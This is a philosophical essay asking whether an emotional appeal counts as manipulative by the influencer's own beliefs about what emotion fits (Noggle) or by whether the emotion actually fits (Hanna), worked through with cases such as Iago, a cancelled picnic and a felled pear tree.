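# Whose standard decides whether an emotional appeal is manipulative: the influencer's own judgment or actual fit

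## Emotional appeals, fitting emotions and the question of whose standard

Manipulation, in the sense that concerns philosophers, is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. People accuse advertisers, politicians, charities and relatives of it, and conversational AI systems now raise the same worry. Much of it works through the emotions, as when one person stirs up guilt, fear, pity or anger in another, who then acts on the feeling.

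Not every emotional appeal is manipulative, and it is hard to tell which ones are. Few people would call a graphic picture of what smoking does to a lung manipulative, even though it may give a smoker no new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses examples like this against theories that count any influence that bypasses reason as manipulation. Widening "reason" to include emotion does not help much, since one still has to sort the good appeals from the bad.

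In the draft paper *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill tells two stories about a father, Mike, who spends a weekend pressuring his daughter Janice. In one, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and Mike repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike repeatedly tells her that what she did was wrong. She feels guilty and returns it. Barnhill counts the holiday story as manipulation but not the embezzlement story, even though Janice feels the same emotion in both, Mike is equally persistent, and he gets his way each time.

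An obvious explanation is that embezzlement is something to feel guilty about and a holiday is not. Several philosophers have built a theory on that thought, most of them starting from Robert Noggle's version. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks for what a varied set of cases have in common: a swindler posing as a police officer, Satan tempting the fasting Christ, a grown man sulking until his friend gives in, and students who supposedly trained the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway. In each case, he argues, someone tries to lead someone else astray. He pictures the manipulator as working three psychological "levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should be appropriate. On his view, someone acts manipulatively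 when they try to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

This is a norm-deviation account, which holds that influence is manipulative when it moves someone's mental states away from the norms that govern them. (From here on, "influencer" means the person or system doing the influencing and "target" means the person being influenced, whether or not the influence is manipulative.) If you describe starving children to a friend in vivid detail so that she gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves, Noggle says you have not manipulated her. Using the same kind of vivid description to make her give something more weight than you think it deserves would be manipulative.

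Noggle adds in a footnote that, since hardly anyone's emotions are ideal to begin with, an influencer need only try to move the target further from the ideal than she already is to count as manipulating her. Inflaming an already excessive grudge is therefore manipulative, but talking a panicking friend down to a worry that is still excessive is not. Micha Werner, a critic of the theory, restates the baseline in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), saying that the manipulator leaves the target's attitudes less close to the ideal than they would otherwise have been. This also covers keeping someone angry who was about to calm down.

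Noggle's account does not cover everything people call manipulation. Nagging, peer pressure and the threat of a friend's displeasure seem to work by making refusal unpleasant, and it is hard to say which faulty mental state they produce. Barnhill thinks the account is almost right but too broad, because someone can tempt a person into excessive selfishness, and so make her fall short of an ideal, without manipulating her. Neither objection affects the core case, in which an influencer arouses an emotion that the situation does not merit.

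### What makes an emotion fitting

"Merit" here means fittingness. To fear something is to take it as dangerous, and to be angry at someone is, roughly, to take her as having done wrong or slighted someone. An emotion is fitting when its object is as the emotion presents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion gives the example of fearing a shark swimming beside you, which is fitting because the shark is dangerous.

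The same entry distinguishes fit from warrant and from coherence with one's beliefs, which are easy to confuse with it. Suppose the shark is a realistic replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control. Your fear does not fit, since nothing dangerous is there, but it is what philosophers call warranted, because you had every reason to feel it. Now suppose you believe flying is dangerous and fear it. Your fear coheres with your belief but does not fit, because accidents are so rare. Othello's jealousy fails to fit in the same way. In Shakespeare's play, Iago gives Othello apparent evidence that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, including a misplaced handkerchief that turns up in another man's possession. Othello's jealousy coheres with what he now believes, and one could argue that the evidence warrants it, but it does not fit because Desdemona has been faithful.

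Warrant could be a separate standard, under which an emotion would be assessed by whether the evidence available at the time made it reasonable to feel. Fear of the replica would meet this standard.

Whether an emotion fits also differs from whether it is good to have. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have argued for this distinction since 2000. They use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it. A sexist joke can be funny, in which case amusement fits, although it may be wrong to be amused and being seen laughing may have bad consequences. An emotion can also be useful without fitting. A customer who has lost his receipt may get a refund by raging at a clerk who has done nothing to deserve it.

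An emotion can also be admirable without being fitting. *Rational Sentimentalism* (Olson, 2023), a review of the book in which D'Arms and Jacobson develop their view, repeats their example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think worse of him if he felt no guilt, but guilt does not fit because he did nothing wrong. This is awkward for a norm-deviation account that judges emotional appeals by fit alone. On such an account, a friend who tries to deepen the driver's guilt pushes him away from the norm, however admirable the guilt may be. It also does not count in an influencer's favour that the feeling they aroused did the target good.

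Noggle says "appropriate" where later writers say "fitting", and one of his two ideals for emotion is that it be appropriate to the facts. In his example, Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, but something forces Mary to cancel, which gives Peter cause for a little sadness or regret. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. He need not lie to do this. Noggle says Paul acts manipulatively because regret is the appropriate response and he is trying to produce anger.

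The other ideal concerns attention. Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the idea that emotions make their objects conspicuous. Fear, for example, fixes your mind on an approaching tornado and takes it off everything else. When emotions work well, they make conspicuous what matters. A manipulator can exploit this without arousing any emotion that misrepresents its object. In Noggle's example, Jill's employer may be about to lay people off, and she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack brings up the lay-offs to make her anxious, so that she will be easier to bully. Her anxiety may be entirely fitting, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, and Jack is using it to draw her attention away from what does.

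Philosophers dispute how far anyone can establish which emotions fit. Olson's main complaint about D'Arms and Jacobson's book is that it leaves unclear what fittingness is and how we come to know about it. Philosophers also disagree about whether fit and warrant are fundamentally separate. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter 2025) starts from the puzzle of fearing something that is already over and proposes to explain fittingness through an idealised form of warrant. We can see that a holiday is a poor reason for guilt without settling these disputes, but they matter more in mixed cases, where one person sees grounds for anger and another for mild annoyance.

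### Whose ideal

Such mixed cases are what led Noggle to ask whose view of the ideal should count. Reasonable people disagree, he observes, over whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, shame or regret, hope or worry, and he doubts that there is any objective standard to appeal to. Werner points out that there are two places for the disagreement to arise. People may dispute the general norm, for instance whether directing attention is really what emotions should be good for. Or they may share the norm and dispute what it requires of this person at this moment, which Werner thinks is Noggle's worry. Noggle lists three candidates for the ideal against which to measure an appeal:

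- **The objective ideal.** One compares the aroused emotion with what the target's situation really calls for. Werner calls this option objectivist; the name used here is the standard of actual fit.
- **The target's ideal.** One compares the emotion with what the target herself thinks she ought to feel.
- **The influencer's ideal.** One compares the emotion with what the influencer believes fitting for the target. This is the influencer's standard.

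The words "for the target" mean that the influencer's standard depends on what Paul thinks Peter should feel, not on Paul's own irritation with Mary.

Noggle chooses the influencer's standard, largely by analogy with lying. Claudia Mills's theory concerns bad reasons rather than Noggle's faulty mental states, but she also goes by what the manipulator knows to be bad. Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein instead define manipulation by what is objectively faulty. Barnhill has suggested that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point, in which case studying how people use the word will not settle the question.

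Fewer people defend the target's ideal as the standard, and there are good reasons to reject it. Noggle objects that an influencer may have no idea what the target thinks she ought to feel, and so could manipulate her without knowing it. (This objection also applies to the standard of actual fit.) Werner raises a more damaging objection. Some people are irrationally ready to feel guilty or to submit, and they think they should. A manipulator who exploits that readiness leads them only to reactions they would endorse, so by this standard he isn't manipulating them. Similarly, once Iago has manipulated Othello, Othello regards his own jealousy as exactly what the situation demands. One could repair the standard by asking what Othello would have thought had he known the truth about Desdemona, but that is very close to asking whether his jealousy actually fits.

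### Where the two remaining standards disagree

The two remaining possible standards are whether the influencer believes the emotion is fitting and whether it actually is. In his picnic story, Noggle does not say whether Paul thinks anger would be fitting, though readers naturally assume that he does not. If we vary Paul's belief and Mary's reason for cancelling, we get four cases.

In the usual reading of the story, Mary had no choice, and Paul knows this but stirs up Peter's anger anyway. The anger is unfitting, and Paul believes it is. The same is true of the jealousy Iago provokes in Othello. If instead Mary dropped her friends for a better invitation, and Paul knows this and tells Peter in order to make him angry, then the anger is fitting and Paul believes it is, even though he acts out of spite.

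The standards disagree about the remaining two cases. In the first, Paul makes an honest mistake. He thinks Mary went to a party and that Peter ought to be angry, and he says so heatedly, when in fact her mother was in hospital. Noggle's own example is harsher, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears that he believes are justified. In the second case, Paul thinks Mary's mother is in hospital, but he keeps quiet about it and needles Peter about how little Mary seems to value him. Mary had in fact invented the hospital story and was at the party, so Paul has aroused an emotion that he believed was unfitting but that actually fits.

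| Case | Influencer believes the emotion | The emotion actually | Influencer's standard | Standard of actual fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul knows Mary slighted Peter | fits | fits | not manipulative | not manipulative |
| Honest mistake | fits | does not fit | not manipulative | manipulative |
| Cynic who is right | does not fit | fits | manipulative | not manipulative |
| Iago; Paul as Noggle tells it | does not fit | does not fit | manipulative | manipulative |

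In all four cases the influencer means to arouse the emotion. Neither side thinks that a weather forecaster manipulates her viewers by unintentionally frightening them. The two sides disagree about what else manipulation requires, but this disagreement doesn't show up in Iago's case, because everyone agrees that he manipulates. The four cases also leave out influencers who form no view about whether the emotion fits. Barnhill's example, which Werner discusses, is an extreme narcissist with no opinion about what is ideal for anyone else, and it is unclear which row she belongs in.

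### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

Some of the disagreement may come from people answering different questions. Noggle explicitly takes acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as his basic notion, so his definition covers failed attempts. If Othello had dismissed the handkerchief, Iago would still have acted manipulatively, but Othello would not have been manipulated. On other definitions, the attempt must succeed. In Werner's restatement, the manipulator actually influences the target's attitudes, and Barnhill's definition likewise requires that the target fall short, although for brevity she also calls mere attempts manipulation.

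This affects how we describe the honest mistake. Paul's words leave Peter furious with a friend who was in a hospital. Someone thinking about Peter may well want to say that he was manipulated. Someone thinking about Paul, who said what he believed was true, will want to deny that he acted manipulatively. Perhaps both can be right, though it sounds odd in English to say that someone was manipulated but nobody manipulated them. The positions reverse with the cynic who is right, since Paul schemes but Peter ends up with anger that Mary has earned.

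The dispute remains despite this distinction, because Hanna's and Noggle's definitions both concern what the influencer does. Hanna defines manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. If Paul is sincere but works on Peter's feelings and leaves him thinking less clearly about Mary, his act is manipulative by Hanna's definition but not by Noggle's.

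## Judging by what the influencer believed

On Noggle's definition, whether Paul acted manipulatively depends entirely on what he had in mind. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones very angry about something. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we need to know how angry he thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his words to affect Jones's anger.

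Noggle gives no numbers, but a scale from 0 (calm) to 10 (fury) makes it easier to see how the findings combine. Suppose a neighbour has cut down Jones's pear tree, and Smith gives Jones his opinion of the neighbour. Smith thinks the loss merits an anger of 6, thinks Jones is at 3, and expects to bring him up to 5. By Smith's reckoning, this would shrink the gap between Jones's anger and the right level from 3 points to 1. Smith isn't acting manipulatively, because he is trying to narrow the gap, but he would be if he were trying to widen it. The table starts from this case and changes one of Smith's beliefs at a time.

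| Smith thinks Jones should be at | Smith thinks Jones is at | Smith expects to bring him to | Gap before | Gap after | Does Smith act manipulatively? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | no |
| **3** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | **6** | 5 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | **10** | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | **8** | 3 | 2 | unclear |

If Smith thinks the tree was half dead and an anger of 3 is plenty, the same speech with the same expected effect becomes manipulative. It also becomes manipulative if Smith thinks Jones is already at 6, where he should be, because then Smith is talking him out of anger that Smith thinks he ought to feel. Smith might do this if he is the neighbour's friend and wants Jones to let the matter drop. Soothing someone can therefore be manipulative, though people tend to think of manipulators as inflaming others.

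The last row is a problem. Smith expects Jones to end up at 8, which Smith considers excessive, but 8 is closer than 3 to the 6 he thinks right. By Noggle's footnote, a manipulator tries to move the target further from the ideal, and Smith expects to move Jones closer to it. But Noggle also says that anyone who tries to incite an inappropriate emotion acts manipulatively, and Smith believes that 8 is inappropriate. Noggle doesn't discuss such a case. The natural repair is to split the movement at 6, so that Smith does nothing manipulative in bringing Jones up to that level but acts manipulatively in pushing him past it.

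Noggle's definition also requires an attempt, so it is not enough that Smith expects Jones's reaction. Suppose Smith is sure that Jones will fly into a rage of 10, but tells him about the tree because Jones has a right to know. The numbers match the fourth row, but Smith is only breaking bad news. To call him manipulative, one has to establish that he spoke in order to get Jones to 10.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* objects to this requirement in accounts like Noggle's on the grounds that manipulators rarely care whether anyone's emotions violate a norm. On this view, Smith wants Jones to sue the neighbour, and Jones's excess anger is a side effect. The paper instead treats manipulators as negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the target. Noggle can reply, at least in Smith's case, that Smith does aim at the excess because it is his means: Jones will sue if his anger is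 at 10 but not if it is at 6. Smith has to believe that this anger is more than is fitting, but he need not aim at it under that description. The objection has more force in the case of a campaigner who has never considered whether the audience's anger is fitting and would be just as happy if it were.

The table leaves out how much anger the loss really merits, how angry Jones really is, and whether Smith succeeds. Smith may think Jones's anger is at 6 when Jones is hiding anger of 9. If Smith then tries to talk him down to 5 for the neighbour's sake, Smith acts manipulatively by this standard, even if Jones ends up nearer to 6 than before.

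The same calculation works for attention, Noggle's other ideal for emotion. In his example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, but he sulks to get his way again. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he may not be trying to change any of her beliefs. He is playing on her sympathy to make his preference weigh more with her than it should. The calculation then compares the weight Hansel thinks his preference deserves tonight, the weight he thinks Gretel gives it, and the weight he expects her to give it after he sulks.

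Noggle also discusses cases in which one person moves another into a non-ideal state as a step towards an ideal one. For example, Smith might enrage Jones to get him to stand up for himself, planning to calm him afterwards. Noggle classes this first step as manipulation, though he allows that it may sometimes be permissible.

### The parallel with lying

Noggle's main argument for judging by the influencer's beliefs is that we judge liars in the same way. You lie if you tell someone something you don't believe, even if it happens to be true. Lying seems to be one way of acting manipulatively, so the same standard should apply to both. Otherwise, Noggle says, a person could count as acting manipulatively when she asserted something she took to be both true and relevant, but not when she told a sneaky lie to get someone to do something. He finds both results absurd. He thinks symmetry then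 favours using the influencer's beliefs to judge appeals to desires and emotions as well.

This argument can be resisted in several ways. Werner points out that some philosophers think a lie must also be false, in which case the parallel would require the aroused emotion to be unfitting as well as believed to be unfitting. He also reports that Jason Hanna, who defends the standard of actual fit, would stop grouping manipulating with lying. Manipulating could also be compared to misinforming. A person can misinform you without lying, and whether she has misinformed you depends on the facts. If manipulating is more like misinforming than like lying, the analogy supports the standard of actual fit. Noggle would say that misinforming can be innocent while manipulation has something conniving about it, but Hanna disputes this.

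Werner gives a reason why the step from belief to emotion is weaker than it looks. A liar contradicts her own view of what she is talking about, so to avoid lying she only has to keep her statements in line with her beliefs. Smith can push Jones to 10 without asserting anything he disbelieves, just by dwelling on the stump. To avoid manipulating Jones, he needs a view about what someone else should feel and a view about which ways of producing that feeling are acceptable. Noggle himself finds a related difference when he asks why manipulation is wrong. He says the practice of making assertions includes an expectation that people will tell the truth, but social life in general has no comparable agreement against manipulation, though friendships do.

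The parallel shows that the influencer's standard is coherent and that we already use something like it. It also explains why people think badly of Smith even when Jones ignores him. But it doesn't show that "manipulative" must work the same way as "lying".

### Whether the influencer can tell

Noggle also argues that it makes little sense to forbid people to act manipulatively if they can't tell when they are doing so. Smith may not know what Jones thinks is appropriate to feel, and he may be wrong about what the loss of the tree really merits. He can be sure only of his own opinion. If the definition goes by that opinion, then Smith, at least, can always know whether he acted manipulatively.

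This assumes that people know their own minds rather well. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper about manipulating people for their own good, treats manipulative behaviour as intentional, but not necessarily as entirely deliberate or transparent to the person doing it. For years, Smith may have wanted Jones to be furious because of his own quarrel with the neighbour, while telling himself that he was only being supportive. He may never have asked himself how much anger the loss merits. Noggle claims only that Smith is in a position to know, which can be true even if Smith hasn't looked. But if Smith has persuaded himself that 10 is fitting, looking won't help him.

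A rule may also make sense even if people can break it without knowing. Many legal systems hold a shop liable for selling contaminated food even if the shopkeeper didn't know about the contamination, partly to make shopkeepers check. One could reply that such rules determine liability, whereas Noggle is concerned with guilt. He later suggested using different standards for personal guilt and public policy.

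Even for guilt, the argument supports only part of the influencer's standard because, as Werner observes, a guilty mind can be necessary for manipulation without being sufficient. A definition might require that Smith believe the anger excessive and also require something else, such as that it actually is excessive. Whenever Smith acted manipulatively, he would then be able to know that he believed the anger excessive, which answers Noggle's worry about innocent people breaking the rule unawares. However, he could abandon a scheme or carry it through without being certain whether it was manipulative.

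The two standards also differ less in practice than the argument suggests. Suppose Smith resolves to arouse only anger that really fits. He still has to go by what he believes fits, as he would under the influencer's standard, but he now has a reason to check his facts before he speaks.

### The target's own view

Noggle uses the same argument to reject the target's ideal as the standard, but a more serious objection is that some people are already too ready to feel guilty. Janice, the daughter in Barnhill's story, might think a good daughter would feel guilt at 9 on the scale for worrying her parents with a holiday, when she is in fact at 4. If her father, Mike, privately thinks the holiday merits a 1 at most but works her up to 8, he has helped her by her own ideal, because the gap shrinks from 5 to 1, even though the gap from his ideal grows from 3 to 7.

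This is a good reason to drop the target's standard, but it doesn't favour the influencer's standard over actual fit. If a holiday merits no guilt, Mike fails the standard of actual fit too.

The same is true of another advantage Noggle claims. Conditioning, like vivid description, can be benign or manipulative depending on where it leads. It can bring a patient's desires into line with what she thinks she has reason to do, which is therapy, or it can implant a desire she has no reason to have. Noggle concludes that no list of forbidden techniques can capture manipulation and that we should go by the direction in which the influencer intends to move the target. His argument against lists is persuasive, but someone who judges by actual fit also goes by direction, and judges it by what actually fits the target's situation rather than by what the influencer believes.

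### Mills's bad reasons and Dowding's shared emotions

Other theorists use similar standards without Noggle's picture of levers and settings. For Mills, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, "where the manipulator himself knows these to be bad reasons" (quoted in Noggle 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*, a survey of theories of political manipulation). On her view, a person who passes on a poor argument in good faith is therefore not a manipulator. In his earlier paper, Noggle takes Mills to be judging by what the manipulator thinks are bad reasons, which would make her standard the same as his.

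Strictly, though, nobody can know that a good reason is bad. Suppose Smith tells Jones that the neighbour felled the tree out of spite. Smith thinks this is nonsense, but it is true. He believed he was offering a bad reason, but he didn't know it was bad, because it was good. Read literally, Mills requires both that the reasons are bad and that the manipulator knows it. Her standard would then agree with Noggle's when someone offers a bad reason he sincerely thinks is good, but not when, like Smith, he offers a good reason he thinks is bad.

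Noggle objects that Mills's account does not easily cover emotional manipulation. On her account, a manipulator tries to persuade, but a friend who sulks or someone who needles a person into a rage may offer no reasons at all.

The political theorist Keith Dowding deals with emotion directly in *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018). He doesn't define manipulation. As Noggle summarises his work, he lists conditions under which an attempt to persuade is neither coercive nor manipulative. Two of them concern emotion:

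- The emotions that the persuader expresses must be genuine.
- Whatever arouses the emotion in the target must be what aroused it in the persuader.

Noggle illustrates the requirement of a common cause with a politician who fears immigration because he expects immigrants to become citizens and vote for the other party. The politician gets voters to share his fear by presenting immigrants as criminals. He violates the requirement because he and the voters fear immigration for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Dowding with Mills and Noggle because Dowding's conditions exclude appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share.

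However, an influencer can share an emotion without thinking it fitting, or think it fitting without sharing it. A fire-safety trainer who no longer fears burning fat may still think that new kitchen staff should. She passes Noggle's test but fails Dowding's. That doesn't make her a manipulator on Dowding's account, because he offers his conditions as enough to rule out manipulation and doesn't say that everyone who breaks them manipulates.

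The reverse case is harder for Dowding. Suppose Smith is hot-tempered and knows it. The stump put his anger at 9, and he thinks about 4 would be right for Jones. He still describes the stump to Jones in the same terms, in order to get him to 9. Smith's anger is genuine and has the same cause as Jones's, so he meets both conditions on emotion, but by Noggle's standard he acts manipulatively. Dowding could appeal to another of his conditions, that the persuader must intend the two of them to learn the truth together or come to an agreement. But if that condition is what excludes Smith, sharing the emotion is not enough. It is therefore safer to treat a faked emotion as a warning sign than to treat a sincere one as evidence that the appeal is not manipulative.

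### Who else can tell

Noggle accepts that it is difficult for others to find out Smith's three beliefs. He concludes that we should teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts and not rely on blaming or punishing others for theirs. He notes the awkward consequence that we usually know enough about someone's mind to blame them only when we are close to them, and with friends and family there are generally better remedies than blame. He also suspects that this difficulty helps explain why laws forbid fraud and perjury but not most other manipulation.

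Werner credits the philosopher Kate Manne with noticing that this difficulty mirrors Noggle's objection to the target's standard. Noggle objects that the influencer can't tell whether he is acting manipulatively under that standard, but under Noggle's own, neither the target nor an observer can tell. Noggle doesn't raise this problem when he chooses between the standards.

Werner suggests why Noggle might think his side of the problem is less serious. If preventing manipulation matters more than assigning blame for it afterwards, it is better for the influencer to be the one who knows whether an appeal is manipulative. This works for influencers who want to behave well, but it does little about Iago, who knows what he is doing and doesn't mind. Targets also have reasons to detect manipulation besides blaming someone. Jones, for example, would like to know whether to trust Smith the next time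 Smith is indignant on his behalf.

How bad the problem is depends on the evidence. People infer what others believe, as courts do when they decide whether a false statement was a lie. Noggle's point is that emotional appeals require more of this inference. To identify a lie, we compare what the speaker said with what he believed. To show that Smith was manipulative, we also need to know what he thought Jones's state of mind was and what effect he expected. Smith's behaviour can provide evidence of what he believed. He may have told his wife that the tree was worthless, or shrugged when the same thing happened to someone he had no wish to stir up. He may have withheld a fact that he knew would calm Jones, such as the neighbour's offer to pay. None of this is conclusive, because he might have changed his mind or forgotten about the offer, but we can still say that Smith probably acted manipulatively.

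The difficulty gets worse when an appeal has many authors, a problem Noggle raises for his own kind of theory in his survey of political manipulation. Dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and several may write a politician's speech. Suppose the researcher thinks the fear is justified, the director thinks it is exaggerated, and the candidate who approved the advertisement hasn't thought about it. For the message to count as manipulative, the theory might require that everyone involved thinks the reasons are bad, that most of them do, or that the person with the final say does. Noggle lists these options without choosing one. He thinks the problem may not matter for a theory that guides moral judgments about individuals, but he calls it serious for politics.

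### Which of the influencer's beliefs count

Werner argues that the standard has problems even where it should be strongest, in guiding an influencer who sincerely wants to avoid manipulating anyone. On his reading, it makes two demands. The endorsement requirement is that the influencer go by ideals she accepts. The identification requirement is that those ideals concern what is right for the target, so she must take account of how the target differs from her. Werner thinks these requirements are in tension and that the influencer's standard doesn't settle how far to follow each.

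Smith could arrive at his first number in three ways. He could ask how angry he would be if he had lost the tree himself, with his own temperament and indifference to gardening, and the answer might be 3. He could imagine being Jones in every respect, including Jones's conviction that any trespass is an outrage, and the answer might be 9, but he would then have more or less replaced his own ideals with Jones's. Or he could keep his own view of what trespass merits but allow for the fact that Jones planted the tree with his late wife, and arrive at 6. If Smith thinks Jones is at 3 and expects to bring him to 5, he acts manipulatively if his first number is 3, but not if it is 6 or 9.

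Werner thinks this may explain why the philosophers Alexander Fischer and Christian Illies read Noggle as defending the target's standard. In Werner's view, saying how the influencer should settle the matter requires taking a position on what is really ideal for the target, which the influencer's standard was supposed to avoid. He sketches what a conscientious influencer would have to do, which is much more than consult her own opinion. Among other things, she would have to allow for the target's different situation and interests, be aware of her own limitations and be open to discussing the target's reasons.

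The objection is strongest if the influencer has to decide what is good for the target, as Werner often puts it. Fittingness is narrower. Whether anger at the neighbour fits depends mainly on what the neighbour did and what he destroyed. Smith can take the late wife into account as a fact about the loss without adopting Jones's values. Most people do this routinely, as when they say that a remark wouldn't bother them but they can see why it hurt someone else. So in cases of anger or fear, the two requirements often don't conflict much. They conflict more when an emotion depends on what the target cares about or aspires to. Someone who finds a religious vow meaningless has to decide whether a friend's shame at breaking it is fitting "for her", and he can't work out from his own ideals how much of her faith to assume when deciding.

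Werner adds that the influencer's ideals must also cover how an emotion comes about. Smith might raise Jones's anger from 3 to 6 by showing him the stump, or by shouting at him after Jones has gone three nights without sleep. Smith's beliefs about how angry Jones is, should be and will be can be the same in both cases. The influencer's standard can therefore count the shouting as manipulative only if Smith has a view about the proper way to make someone angry and believes he is departing from it.

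## Judging by whether the emotion actually fits

Jason Hanna's account can count Smith's shouting at a sleepless Jones as manipulative even if Smith doesn't think that shouting is a bad way to make Jones angry or that Jones ends up too angry. Hanna's definition requires the intentional use of non-rational means that in fact make the target's deliberation worse, so Smith does have to mean to shout. In one of Hanna's paradigm cases, which Werner quotes from a 2015 article, a person adopts a certain tone of voice because she knows it will put the target off thinking for herself, but the definition doesn't require that knowledge.

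Hanna describes the damage more fully in a later book chapter that shares the article's title, *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*. He writes that a victim of manipulation typically acts on bad reasons, or ignores or plays down considerations that matter. He is defending "nudges", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive ways of steering people towards better choices, such as putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria. Hanna argues that, on his account, most nudges that work on people's desires are not manipulative. A pupil who takes the salad because she saw it first is hardly thinking worse than one who takes the chips for the same reason. The cafeteria manager's beliefs about good reasons for choosing lunch make no difference to whether the nudge is manipulative.

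To hold this view, Hanna has to give up the comparison between manipulating and lying. That removes the premise of Noggle's main argument for the influencer's standard, but it also means Hanna can't use Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is wrong, which depends on the same comparison. The natural replacement is that the target has a complaint because someone made her thinking worse, whatever that person intended.

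Sunstein's support for the fit standard is less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him beside Hanna among those who define manipulation by what is objectively faulty, but only with a "see also" to one page of his 2016 book, *The Ethics of Influence*. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. That test depends on neither the influencer's opinion nor whether the emotion fits. A speaker who rushes an audience into a fear that the facts justify could still be manipulative under this definition, because the audience has no time to think.

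Hanna's test is also about deliberation, which usually but not always suffers when an emotion doesn't fit. Conversely, Jill's anxiety about the lay-offs may fit perfectly and still make her decide badly about the holidays. Hanna's idea is that whether an appeal is manipulative depends on the facts, and the standard of actual fit applies this idea to the emotion itself.

### How to apply the standard

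Suppose Ruth goes door to door telling her neighbours that there is lead in their tap water. She is upset, and she shows them a photograph of a child with lead poisoning. By the end of the evening, everyone on the street is afraid of the water and furious with the water company.

Judging her appeal by actual fit means checking the neighbours' fear and anger separately against the facts, since one can fit when the other doesn't. Their fear fits if the water is dangerous, and their anger fits if the company has wronged them. If there is lead in the water but it comes from the old pipes inside the houses, which the company neither owns nor maintains, the fear fits and the anger doesn't.

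The second step is easier with a list of what common emotions present as true:

| Emotion | What it presents as true | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | something threatens her or what she cares about | how likely the harm is, and how bad |
| Anger | someone has wronged or slighted her | who did it, and whether they could have helped it |
| Guilt | she has done wrong | what she did, and whether it was wrong |
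| Jealousy | a rival has the affection she wants for herself | whether there is a rival |
| Regret | something she wanted has not happened | whether it has really fallen through |

Noggle notes that several negative emotions share the condition that the person wants something to be so and thinks it isn't. They differ in their further conditions. Peter can regret the picnic as soon as Mary cancels, but his anger fits only if she was at fault.

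An emotion has to fit in strength as well as kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Suppose the difference comes from fear. Both statements describe the same risk, so if they produce clearly different levels of fear, at least one level doesn't fit. To meet the standard of actual fit, a surgeon has to ask how much fear a 10% risk of death merits, given what the operation is for.

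This standard also changes who can judge. To judge Smith by Noggle's standard, one must know three of Smith's beliefs. To judge him by actual fit, one must know how angry the loss of the tree should make Jones, how angry he was and how angry he became, all of which Jones's friends can investigate. They still have to show that Smith meant to influence Jones's feelings, but that is usually easier to establish than Smith's private opinion of the tree.

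An emotional appeal can seem manipulative even when the emotion fits. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who makes sexist comments to enrage his opponents, because he expects their outrage to put off undecided voters. The opponents' anger is reasonable, but the politician seems to be manipulating them. Noggle's other ideal for emotion, the one about attention, may cover part of the case, since the opponents spend the week on his remarks when they could have been discussing his record. Someone could also argue that he manipulates only the voters, by provoking his opponents. If neither answer works, the case counts against both standards, because the anger fits and the politician thinks it does.

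### Noggle's own starting point

Before he asks whose ideal should count, Noggle describes fit much as Hanna's side would. He says that when someone wants something to be the case, positive emotions such as joy and hope are appropriate if they believe it is true or likely, and negative emotions are appropriate if they believe it is false or unlikely. But he adds that these beliefs should be true. If I am happy that something has happened when it hasn't, my happiness is "not ideally appropriate". He calls Othello's jealousy inappropriate because the belief behind it is false, and he doesn't mention what Iago thinks.

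Noggle turns to the influencer's view only later, when he considers how often people disagree about what is appropriate. This is consistent with his account of fit in terms of the facts, because Iago needs some notion of fit to believe that an emotion fits, and that account supplies one. But this need makes it harder for Noggle to be a thorough sceptic about actual fit. If nothing ever settled how angry Jones should be, it would be unclear what Smith believes when he believes that 6 is right. One could answer that Smith is only expressing an attitude. Werner points out that Noggle's account neither requires nor rules out that view.

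### Fit to the facts and fit to the evidence

"Actual fit" can mean fit with the facts or fit with the evidence. Suppose Ruth had the water tested, and the laboratory's letter reported three times the legal limit of lead because the laboratory had mixed up the samples. Her street's water was clean, so the neighbours' fear doesn't fit the facts. Like fear of the replica shark, though, it was reasonable on the evidence, since nobody had any reason to doubt the laboratory. Ruth moved her neighbours away from what they should have felt if fit depends on the facts, but not if it depends on the evidence.

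The definitions on Hanna's side don't specify whether "for the worse" means worse in light of the truth or worse in light of what anyone could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to accounts that treat manipulation as interfering with people's responses to reasons. Reasons can be objective, subjective or of several other kinds, and such an account is difficult to evaluate until the theorist says which kind manipulation interferes with.

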